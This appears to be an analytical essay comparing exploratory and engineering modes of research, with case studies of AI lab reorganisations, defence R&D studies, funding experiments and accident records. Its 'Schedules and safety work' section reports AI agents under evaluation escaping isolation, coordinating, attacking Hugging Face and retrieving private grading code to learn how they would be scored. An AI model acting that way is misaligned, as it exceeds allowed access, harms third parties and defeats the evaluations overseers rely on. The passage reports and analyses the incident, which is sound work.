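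In November 2025, two years and seven months after the merger, Gemini 3 briefly put Google ahead of its rivals. The merger had ended the split between laboratories that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had complained about in his memo, but competition for processors continued, now mostly within DeepMind. For *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Two of them said that limited computing and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too little for areas that later proved critical, such as coding. DeepMind also had to compete with Google's cloud business for chips.

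### Hassabis becomes chair

In May 2026 Google announced that it would release its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July. According to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritise coding. One of them said that in the summer of 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals moved ahead on coding and on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in both areas.

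These accounts suggest two different faults. If managers concentrated on chat and neglected coding, Google had firm direction towards the wrong goal. If too many project leaders disagreed, it had too little direction. Both could have happened, since a company can agree on its main goal and still argue about the rest. Neither account supports the view that more central control would have produced Gemini 3.5 Pro on time.

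On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would give up daily management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) explained that Pichai wanted to speed up work on Gemini, and Hassabis wanted time for science and for the wider consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a very broad range of tasks. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams serving developers. He reports directly to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive.

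Dean left the same day to start a company with three other prominent Google researchers. Google said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The next day Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure.

Accounts differ on how much the overhaul changed. The Information argued that it mattered little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Five of Cai's sources agreed that he had overseen model development for more than a year. But several engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

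The overhaul probably formalised a shift towards engineering mode that had been under way for years. The departures may matter more than the new titles. Three of Cai's sources said that staff under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams. If the teams lose that freedom, DeepMind will have become less exploratory without announcing it.

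By December the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) was calling DeepMind an "AI product factory". It listed releases from the previous few weeks, including models for reasoning and coding, tools for building agents, speech software and a generator of virtual worlds. But the list gives little indication of how much research continued alongside these products.

### Gemini 4 was already in training

The dates show that Google's overhaul was less effective than the release of the first Gemini 4 model ten weeks later makes it look. Developers first pre-train a model, which learns from an enormous amount of data, and then adjust it in post-training to behave usefully and reliably.

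| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the overhaul |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Pichai announces that pre-training of Gemini 4 has started | 14 days before |
| 5 August | Google changes DeepMind's leadership | |
| 23 September | Kavukcuoglu says that Gemini 4 is in early post-training | 49 days after |
| 13 October | The first version, Gemini 4 Argon, becomes generally available | 69 days after |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon, open only to selected users, takes first place on a leading index of AI models | 84 days after |

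The first date comes from *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), in which Pichai called the training run Google's most ambitious yet. In his note of 5 August, Hassabis also praised the team's progress on Gemini 4. Google must have settled much of the model's design, and gathered most of the people and processors for it, under the old arrangement.

At least one important choice came even earlier. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), Kavukcuoglu said in September that after Gemini 3.1 came out in February, the company had stepped back from its large models and worked on the smaller Flash models to learn as fast as possible. Small models are cheaper to train, so researchers can try more ideas on them. If that helped Gemini 4, some of the credit belongs to work done during a period that outsiders saw mainly as a series of missed deadlines.

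The overhaul could still have affected the last stages of work on Gemini 4. Kavukcuoglu wanted to release early results from post-training as soon as possible, and The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reported in September that the release was close. Clearer authority may have saved some weeks of argument. A model that Google began planning after August 2026 would be a fairer test of the new structure.

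Outsiders who blamed the old structure made a similar mistake. Two days after the overhaul, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote of DeepMind's "long term failure" in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, but less than twelve weeks later a Gemini model led the index. In August, the forecasting company FutureSearch had estimated that Gemini 4 would most likely arrive around June 2027, and it arrived eight months before that date. FutureSearch also recorded that Argon entered the index only in ninth place, so even the release date was a poor guide to the quality of the Gemini 4 models.

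Companies also tend to reorganise after a bad spell, and a bad spell often ends by itself. Suppose four equally good companies are ranked at random with each generation of models, and the one ranked last reorganises. Its next model will rank higher three times out of four even if the reorganisation has no effect.

### Meta replaces its Llama organisation

Meta's change was more drastic. The company had become a leading developer of AI models that anyone could download, which it called Llama. But Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Meta put off releasing the largest version. On 30 June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that the company would bring its AI work together in a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. His stated aim was to give everyone a "personal superintelligence".

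Zuckerberg chose an outsider, Alexandr Wang, to run it. Wang had co-founded Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Meta had just paid about $14 billion for 49% of the company. Meta also recruited heavily from its rivals. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) notes that competition for talent that year pushed a few elite researchers' pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

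In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its older research, product and infrastructure teams, but spared the small new group building its next large models. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. The following month Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's fundamental research laboratory in 2013, said he was leaving to start a company. He had long argued that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence.

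The new organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg's announcement. Meta had recovered some ground by August, when the head of Artificial Analysis, which produces the index that Gemini later led, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model now ranked behind Meta's, among others.

This is better evidence that reorganising helps than Gemini 4 is, because the new team had time to make the main decisions about its model. It is still hard to say what made the difference, because Meta changed its leaders, researchers, pay and structure within a few months, and hiring dozens of its rivals' best people might have produced a better model without the other changes. The recovery also covers only the work that Meta chose to concentrate on. Any loss from cutting the older research teams would take years to appear, and might appear at another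 company.

### Microsoft absorbs AI Frontiers

In early September 2026 Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people in Microsoft Research, into Microsoft AI, a much larger division. Two months later John Langford, one of the group's founders, published a blog post titled *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026). It gives an unusually detailed account of a conflict between exploratory research and a company's main engineering effort, though Langford was on the losing side.

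After ChatGPT came out, Langford decided that research at Microsoft had to become more organised. A researcher working alone on a clever idea would probably finish late, and could not build comparison models strong enough to show that the idea was worth using. He and several colleagues therefore set up AI Frontiers in 2023 to run larger, coordinated projects. He says the way they chose their work fell in the "messy middle" between orders from above and free choice from below.

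The group produced a good deal for its size. Much of its work was on agents, including AutoGen, a system for coordinating them, and Fara, which can operate a computer. Researchers in New York looked for better ways to design and train models. The group also shared its code for training small models with the rest of Microsoft Research. Langford knew of at least three other efforts at Microsoft to build similar software. Central managers hope to remove this kind of duplication.

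He grants that the move could make sense on the surface, since each side was ahead in some areas and together they could concentrate their efforts. But he describes the philosophy of Microsoft AI's leaders, who came from the start-up Inflection, as scaling and "aggressively not research". He writes that they believed better models come from making them larger and improving the data, which left little place for his group's search for new methods. He could not get the group's innovations adopted or even seriously considered.

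Langford concedes that the returns to scale are much more predictable than the returns to research. March gives a similar reason for why organisations drift from exploration to exploitation. Langford argues that research can still be worth more, citing experiments at the Chinese company ByteDance which suggest that a variant of one of his group's designs might perform as well as a model twice its size. With industry investment approaching a trillion dollars, halving the cost of training and running models would save an enormous amount.

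The calculation depends on whether the gain persists in the largest models, and many gains may not. A company can find out by running a series of increasingly large tests. Each test costs far less than a full training run, so refusing even to test would be hard to defend.

Whether Microsoft AI really refused is less certain. When its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025, he presented research as part of the team's job. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as research, since choosing data and measuring how models improve with size also involve many experiments. Langford was also seeking a share of limited computing for his own group's ideas, and a manager who turned some down might describe those decisions as setting priorities.

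Langford left the company, and he says every other founding leader of AI Frontiers seems to have come to a similar conclusion. He considered returning to Microsoft Research but felt that good work there no longer led to good things, which had been the laboratory's basic bargain. He also thought his work there would have no path to real use, so the freedom to choose his own problems was of limited value to him. At Bell Labs, by contrast, development engineers were working on the transistor within weeks.

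### Exploration at OpenAI and in start-ups

OpenAI built GPT-3 before Google had a comparable model, partly by concentrating people and computing power on one large model. By 2026 some OpenAI researchers were complaining about that concentration. Jerry Tworek, who had led much of the work on models that reason step by step before answering, left in January 2026 after almost seven years. He said he wanted to explore types of research that were hard to do at OpenAI.

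The Financial Times reported in February that OpenAI was favouring ChatGPT over longer-term research. Current and former employees told it that researchers working on things other than language models struggled to get enough computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this description, saying that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment and included hundreds of projects started by researchers themselves.

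Tworek's departure carries some weight because he had worked on reasoning models, which were part of the company's main work and one of its greatest successes. But a person who leaves to start something new will naturally stress what the old employer would not support, and Chen had an interest in reassuring the researchers who stayed.

Some researchers have tried to solve the problem by founding companies. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said that a safe superintelligence would be the company's only goal and product, and that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. In April 2025 investors valued the company at $32 billion, though it had no product on sale.

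Safe Superintelligence only partly fits exploratory mode. It has a named product, like an engineering project, but no public deadline or design. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research, this time with much larger computers. He argued that a small company was less disadvantaged than its budget suggested, because large companies use much of their computing to serve customers.

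Dean and his colleagues founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. According to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), Dean said that working outside a public company let the team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. But Alphabet is a founding investor, and Google will supply computing and work with the company on research into machine-learning systems. This may be a fairly cheap way for Google to keep a stake in exploratory work that it no longer has to manage.

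It is too early to compare these start-ups with large companies, and a fair comparison will have to include the ones that fail. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars without a product must eventually persuade its investors to wait or find something to sell. Rivals can also hire away its founders, as Meta did with Gross in 2025.

### Experiments and final training runs

Chen's claim about computing is partly testable. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the $5 billion went on experiments, other research and unreleased models, rather than the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

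This makes it believable that research takes most of OpenAI's computing, but it does not settle the dispute with Tworek, because an experiment can serve either exploratory research or engineering development. One team might train fifty small models to choose the best mixture of data for the next version of ChatGPT. Another might use the same amount of computing to test an idea that could replace language models. Epoch AI counts both as experiments, but only the second is the kind of work Tworek said was hard to do. The figures also describe 2024, before most of the disagreement.

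A team with a fixed product and a deadline still has to explore and run many experiments, because nobody can calculate in advance how a new model will behave. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts AI with older technologies, where engineers could usually rely on a scientific theory. AI researchers more often start from a model that works, change something and see what happens. Even regular patterns such as the scaling laws usually apply only in conditions close to those already tested.

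The same mixture shows in how companies employ people. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives all its technical staff one title and says that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". Its engineers are often first authors on its papers, according to the company material that Piskala collected. Microsoft, by contrast, still had a separate research division whose members worked with product teams to pass on their results. That separation gave AI Frontiers its freedom, but also let managers end the arrangement by moving one group.

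Observers can disagree about which mode a company is in because they look at different parts of it. Lee (2025), in *Google and Anthropic approach LLMs differently*, calls Google fundamentally an engineering-oriented company that treats language models as an engineering problem. He cites its custom chips and low prices. Google's cheapest model at the time cost a tenth as much to use as Anthropic's. Cai reports that DeepMind under Hassabis pursued a wider range of research projects than its rivals did. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Google built and ran its models with great engineering discipline while also funding much research that had little to do with them.

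Jared Kaplan, who helped establish the scaling laws at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, has given the strongest recent evidence that research still matters in AI companies. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, he wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more from the same amount of computing, had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high.

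Kaplan's figures count against the scaling-only philosophy that Langford attributes to Microsoft AI. If larger training runs were the main source of progress, the best models should have needed far more computing than Kaplan reports. The figures support Langford's wish for small exploratory groups less directly, because a large, centrally directed team can also improve its methods, for instance by testing hundreds of small changes and keeping those that work. Kaplan also called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods, so a company with good ideas but few processors would still struggle.

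Together, Kaplan's essay and Epoch AI's estimate suggest that the final training run is a poor guide to how a frontier company works. That run is a single expensive attempt by a large team, and it is the part of the work that most resembles building a Saturn V. But most of the computing for development goes to the experiments before it, and perhaps most of the progress comes from them. Who chooses those experiments is therefore a better sign of a company's mode than the size of its largest model.

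### Schedules and safety work

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI said five agents also gained access to its own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

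The clearest institutional failing is that OpenAI's measures to isolate an evaluation meant to measure a danger did not work, and it harmed another company. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

The known facts do not show that engineering mode, with its schedules and pressure to release, led to the attack, though critics of OpenAI may see it that way. Nobody has established that a deadline caused the weak isolation, and an exploratory laboratory with no product could have made the same mistake. The evaluation belonged to both modes. Testing a system before release is standard engineering practice, but running a large number of agents to see what they can do is closer to exploration.

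A single incident also can't show how often incidents happen. A company that runs ten times as many evaluations as its rival, with equal care, should expect ten times as many incidents. To compare two ways of working, an investigator would need to know how many tests each company ran, how capable its agents were, and how many failures it never reported. AI companies have published no data comparable to the flight records Louis Ullian used to estimate the danger of solid-fuel rockets.

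Evidence about schedules comes mostly from staff. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time because the company felt it had to catch up, and said that people were burning out. Exhausted people probably make more mistakes, but the engineer was talking about morale and did not describe any skipped safety work. Gemini 4 was still in safety testing on 23 September, according to ITHome, and Google made the first version available 20 days later. That is a short time, but that alone does not show whether the tests were adequate.

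Staff at other companies have raised more direct concerns. Curi reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and that several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

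These employees see more than outsiders do, but they are not a random sample, and those who worry most have the strongest reason to speak to a reporter. Their influence is easier to establish. Curi explains that top researchers are so scarce that executives have to take their views seriously. OpenAI researchers say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology.

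Curi traces some of this independence to the companies' origins as research laboratories that valued openness and collaboration. If so, part of the exploratory culture continued to check management even after the work became more like engineering. The engineers at Morton Thiokol had no such leverage on the night before Challenger's launch. But this check on management depends on a talent shortage that may not last. It also has limits, as on 1 October, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

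Companies have also begun to admit outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

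An evaluator inside the company can see how people make decisions when a release date is close, which a test of the finished model cannot reveal. Rickover's engineers could observe his contractors in a similar way, but he was the customer and controlled the money, so a contractor could not easily ignore him. Outside evaluators have to rely on other people to act on their reports. If the company delays a report until after a release, it can no longer change that decision and can only help with the next model.

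## What studies of many projects and accidents show

The Manhattan Project and the nuclear aircraft may be poor guides to ordinary projects, because famous projects are mostly spectacular successes or failures. Instead of picking famous cases, some researchers have traced hundreds of discoveries, compared scientists on different kinds of funding, or counted overruns and accidents. Most of these studies, however, lack a good comparison group.

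### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether the research it paid for ended up in weapons. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covers 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Minuteman missile, a cargo aircraft and a howitzer. Teams of scientists and engineers searched each one for science or technology that its predecessor had lacked, then used documents and interviews to trace each idea to the people who first had it. They counted "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. They documented 710 events and estimated that a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many.

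The project classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. It traced only 0.3% to undirected science, which is done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. In 61% of cases the people doing the work had a specific system requirement in mind. The knowledge used in the weapons also came disproportionately from work the department funded. From 1945 to 1963 the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion. If every dollar had been equally useful, industry and the other agencies would have paid for almost 40% of this knowledge, but the department paid for 95% of it, directly or indirectly.

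Scientists objected strongly. According to a news report of the time, *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, federal officials denied that the project was directly relevant to the usefulness of basic research in general, but they proposed using its methods in their own study. The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced the origins of five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules. All five started from research with no practical mission.

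| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense, which buys weapons | National Science Foundation, which funds basic research |
| What it traced | 20 military systems, most of them successors to older ones | Five civilian innovations, up to their first introduction |
| How far back it looked | To 1945 | To the 1850s |
| Share of events from research without a practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |

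Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight's teams found that basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. But the teams did not count research done before 1945. Development of the Bullpup missile began in 1954, so undirected research that took 20 years to reach it would have been too old to count.

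The TRACES figures allow a rough test of how much the cut-off matters. Twenty years before each innovation, about 70% of the research without a practical aim had already happened, but only 38% of the research with one. Of every 100 events, ignoring those older than 20 years would leave about 21 of the 70 without a practical aim and about 19 of the other 30. The share of research without a practical aim would fall from 70% to roughly half. That is still far above 0.3%, so the cut-off can't be the whole explanation.

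The choice of examples also affected the results of Hindsight and TRACES, and each study's results suited its sponsor. Hindsight counted only what a new weapon had and its predecessor lacked, which excluded the science both used. Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, for example, didn't count towards a new guided missile because engineers had also used them to design the previous one. Hindsight's final report suggests that undirected science is useful mainly through this kind of shared knowledge, which engineers learn as undergraduates. TRACES chose new inventions and stopped counting once each had appeared, so it missed the years of engineering that usually follow.

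In *Where Does Innovation Come From?*, published in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore defend Hindsight's cut-off. They point out that the events behind each weapon become fewer going back beyond about five years before its development began. If older research had mattered more, the number should have grown towards the cut-off. This argument is fair for research in general but weaker for undirected science, whose contributions may mostly predate the cut-off. People also forget old work more easily than recent work. And Hindsight gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a better way of making a component.

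The two studies are compatible if they describe different stages of a technology. Directed work supplies most of what improves an existing missile over ten years, while undirected research supplies much of what makes a new kind of device possible over thirty years or more. Neither study can show which kind of research gives better value, because both started from successes. For example, directed research could produce 90% of useful ideas and still be the worse investment if it received 99% of the money.

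Hindsight also contains some evidence in favour of exploratory research. A significant number of the important scientific contributions came from people their field did not regard as the leading experts. In a sample of these cases, the investigators found that the scientist had commonly disagreed with colleagues about which approach was worth pursuing, moved elsewhere, and found a new source of money. The investigators concluded that every field needs several independent sponsors. Neural-network researchers were in a similar position in the 1980s, when DARPA favoured other methods.

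### Funding that tolerates failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the result. If he had not obtained good data before the grant ran out, he would have lost his funding.

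Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether scientists take more risks when failure has milder consequences for them. They compared NIH grants with the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project, and a scientist with poor results had trouble renewing it. The Hughes institute funded scientists rather than specific projects, usually for five years at first. Its first review was lenient, and a scientist who failed a review still received money for two more years.

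In theory, funding that tolerates early failure, rewards long-run success and comes with detailed feedback should encourage exploration. A scientist who expects to lose funding after one bad spell has good reason to stick to methods that already work, and tolerating early failure removes that reason. Rewarding long-run success discourages coasting, and detailed feedback shortens the time spent on bad ideas.

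Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in similar fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but depended mainly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes investigators in earlier publications, funding and other characteristics. They also measured how each scientist's output changed over time.

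| Outcome after appointment | Hughes investigators compared with similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | 96% more |
| Papers that did worse than the scientist's least cited earlier work | 35% more |

The Hughes investigators also moved to newer topics, and a wider range of journals cited them. They published 39% more papers of every kind, so failures made up about the same share of their work as before, while the share of papers that became major successes rose by around 40%. Azoulay and colleagues take the extra failures as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the share of failures barely changed.

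The main weakness is that nobody assigned the funding at random. The Hughes institute's judges studied each finalist's plans in depth, and may have recognised scientists who were about to do their best work. The researchers could match scientists on past publications but not on unpublished ideas. The Hughes investigators also had generous budgets, and the appointment may have attracted better students and more citations. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from tolerance of failure.

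Both sets of scientists in the study were also doing exploratory research. Those on NIH grants had deliverables, but they had proposed the projects themselves and worked in small groups. The study supports giving good researchers more time and freedom, but it provides little evidence about whether the same researchers would have produced a working technology sooner under a central manager with a deadline.

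### Small and large teams

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 to distinguish work that replaces earlier ideas from work that builds on them. A paper has probably turned attention in a new direction if later authors cite it without citing the papers it drew on, and has probably added to an existing line of research if they cite both.

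The disruption score is (a − b) / (a + b + c), where a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The score runs from −1 to 1. Larger teams had lower scores, and the score also tended to fall when the same person moved from a smaller team to a larger one. Large teams more often developed recent, popular ideas, while small teams more often drew on older, less popular ones. This roughly fits March's distinction between exploration and exploitation.

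Later critics have shown that a paper's disruption score can change for reasons unrelated to its originality. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the paper, 40 cite it together with its references, and 100 cite only the references. The score is (60 − 40) / 200, or 0.10. If the paper had also cited a few very popular works, the number of later papers citing only its references might have been 300, and the score would be 0.05 for the same discovery. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025) that longer reference lists lower scores in this way. In their reanalysis, the link between team size and disruption was very small, and it reversed for teams of eight or more.

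Even a perfect disruption score would not separate the effect of team size from how ready a problem was to be divided up. Sponsors tend to form large teams for problems that they already know how to divide, such as sequencing a genome, and any team is least likely to overturn anything when working on such problems. A small team given the same job might do no better. Wu and his colleagues reduced this problem by following individuals and comparing similar topics, but they could not observe why each team was the size it was. Two people built the transistor and a large team made GPT-3, so both fit the general pattern. But GPT-3 changed the direction of its field at least as much as most small-team papers do, so a large team that develops an old idea can still have very disruptive effects.

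### ARPA-style agencies and focused research organisations

Some funders try to combine exploratory research with engineering development. At DARPA and the agencies modelled on it, a programme manager on a temporary appointment chooses a goal, funds several teams to pursue it, and can change or end a project that misses its milestones. The researchers have more freedom than a contractor building a submarine, but less than a Hughes investigator. DARPA is hard to evaluate because it has no obvious comparison group, and its admirers usually cite a few successes, such as the early internet.

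ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, is easier to study because it has records of the applicants it rejected. In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. They later patented more than rejected applicants, start-ups in a related government programme, and other similar companies. They also did better commercially than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than other clean-energy start-ups.

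One might expect this if ARPA-E helps people invent things but does not help much with manufacturing or finding customers. Atlas and Polaris had a military buyer waiting, whereas a company with a better battery has to find one. But with only 25 companies, a moderate commercial benefit could easily have gone undetected. ARPA-E may also have been good at picking inventive companies, which would raise their patent counts even if its money and milestones had no effect.

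The agency's managers seem to use their freedom to take chances. In another study, Goldstein and Kearney found that the managers tended to prefer proposals on which the outside reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. A committee that averages scores would pass over many of these proposals, and might well have passed over Capecchi's third project.

A focused research organisation is a newer hybrid that works in engineering mode to serve exploratory researchers. It is a temporary non-profit company, typically with a few dozen staff or fewer, that builds one tool or data set those researchers need, such as a better method for mapping the connections in a brain. A university laboratory would struggle to keep enough engineers on such a job, and a company might not be able to sell the result.

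The first of these organisations started only in about 2021, with plans for roughly five years of work. Their early results can show whether a team built what it promised, but not whether it did so faster or more cheaply than a group of university laboratories would have. A funder could find this out by keeping records on the strongest proposals it turns down, as ARPA-E did. The tools' full value would take longer to appear, because it depends on what other scientists do with them.

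### Novelty and delivery risk

Hindsight's teams recorded the date of each event, so they could check whether a weapon's technology was ready when its development began. In at least three cases, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft, managers started development after being assured that the necessary knowledge was already available, but the dates showed that these assurances were wrong. About 41% of the events behind Lance, and 60% of those behind the second Minuteman missile, happened after development began.

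The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering attributed excessive optimism to the way engineers judge a proposed weapon, not to bad faith. Engineers extend their experience of earlier weapons, and the further they have to extend it, the more likely they are to be too optimistic. Rickover had said something similar about designers of "academic" reactors. The developers of two naval mines, however, built and demonstrated a prototype before production started, and new ideas arrived at a fairly even rate instead of bunching up after the project was committed.

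In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1959), the RAND economists Marshall and Meckling grouped aircraft and missiles by how large a technical advance each required. Early cost estimates were generally too low, and much worse for the most ambitious projects. The sample was small, and a project's novelty is hard to judge for anyone who already knows how much trouble it caused.

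A later RAND study, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981), used a more objective measure. Merrow, Phillips and Myers counted the steps that nobody had used commercially before in each of 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America. In the second half of its first year, a plant typically produced about 10 percentage points less of its planned output for every new step, so a plant with three new steps would produce almost 30 points less than an otherwise similar plant with none. Plants that handled solid materials lost about another 18 points.

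By that measure, the Circored ironworks should have worried its board from the start, because the plant processed a solid and used new technology at full scale. Nobody could have foreseen the specific faults, but the board could have expected a long and difficult start-up. However, the estimates are averages from one group of industries, based on data that companies volunteered, so there is no reason to expect a software project to lose 10 points for every new component.

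Uncertainty shrinks as a project goes on. Arena and colleagues (2006), also at RAND, found in *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs* that costs rose by an average of 46% over estimates made at the start of engineering development, but by only 16% over estimates made when production was approved. Part of this difference arises because less of the project remains to be predicted when the later estimate is made. Apart from programme length, they found few characteristics that reliably predicted overruns. Novelty is therefore useful for judging risk across a group of projects, but it is a weak guide to the final cost of any one of them.

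A sample of finished weapons also understates delivery risk, because it leaves out cancelled projects such as the nuclear aircraft.

### Accidents without a rate

Accident risk is much harder to study because investigators often know how many accidents happened but not how much work people did. The best long record for a dangerous technology is *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000), which American and Russian specialists compiled at Los Alamos. It separates accidents in plants that process nuclear material from those in experiments and research reactors. The second group includes the accidents that killed Daghlian and Slotin at Los Alamos and the explosion of the SL-1 reactor.

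The review lists more accidents in experiments and research reactors than in processing plants. The purpose of the work explains much of this difference, so the counts alone don't show that exploratory work is more dangerous. Physicists in a critical experiment deliberately bring material close to a chain reaction to measure what happens, while operators of a processing plant try to stay as far from one as they can. An accident in a plant therefore means that several precautions have failed.

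Production has its own dangers. Nearly all the processing accidents involved liquids, which can flow into a container of the wrong shape without anybody noticing. In September 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, used buckets to pour more uranium solution into a tank than it was designed to hold, because this was quicker than the approved method. Two of them died. The job was routine, and the physics was understood well enough that a physicist could have predicted the result.

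Nobody has reliable totals of the hours people spent on either kind of work, so accident rates cannot be calculated. Suppose experiments had twice as many accidents as processing plants. Experimental work would be 20 times as dangerous per hour if experimenters worked a tenth as many hours as plant workers, but equally dangerous if they worked twice as many. Hours may also be the wrong measure, since a physicist may spend months preparing an experiment that is dangerous for ten minutes. Secrecy adds to the problem, because governments may have disclosed serious accidents more fully than minor ones.

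Comparisons of university and industrial laboratories have the same gap. After an explosion injured a student at Texas Tech University in 2010, the US Chemical Safety Board gathered preliminary information on 120 accidents at university laboratories since 2001. Such accidents are therefore not rare, but the board had no complete list of them and no count of the hours worked. American companies have to record serious injuries to employees and can calculate a rate per hour worked. Many of the people in a university laboratory are students, whose injuries may not appear in those records.

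*A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) found that there was little research on the subject and that nobody could say with confidence how often accidents happened. Many chemists believe that university laboratories are more dangerous than company ones, and there are good reasons to think so. Students are inexperienced and leave after a few years, and a professor often has more authority over a laboratory than the university's safety staff. But comparing reported injuries could give the wrong answer, because a company laboratory with strict rules may report more minor accidents than a careless university one.

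## What the mode of work implies for forecasts

An engineering project has a schedule, which a forecaster can correct by looking at how late similar projects ran. Exploratory research has no schedule to correct, because nobody can say how long it will take to find a new idea. It therefore helps forecasters to ask first whether the remaining work on a capability is engineering or still needs a discovery. People now disagree most sharply about the answer for AI.

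### Surface area and the runway

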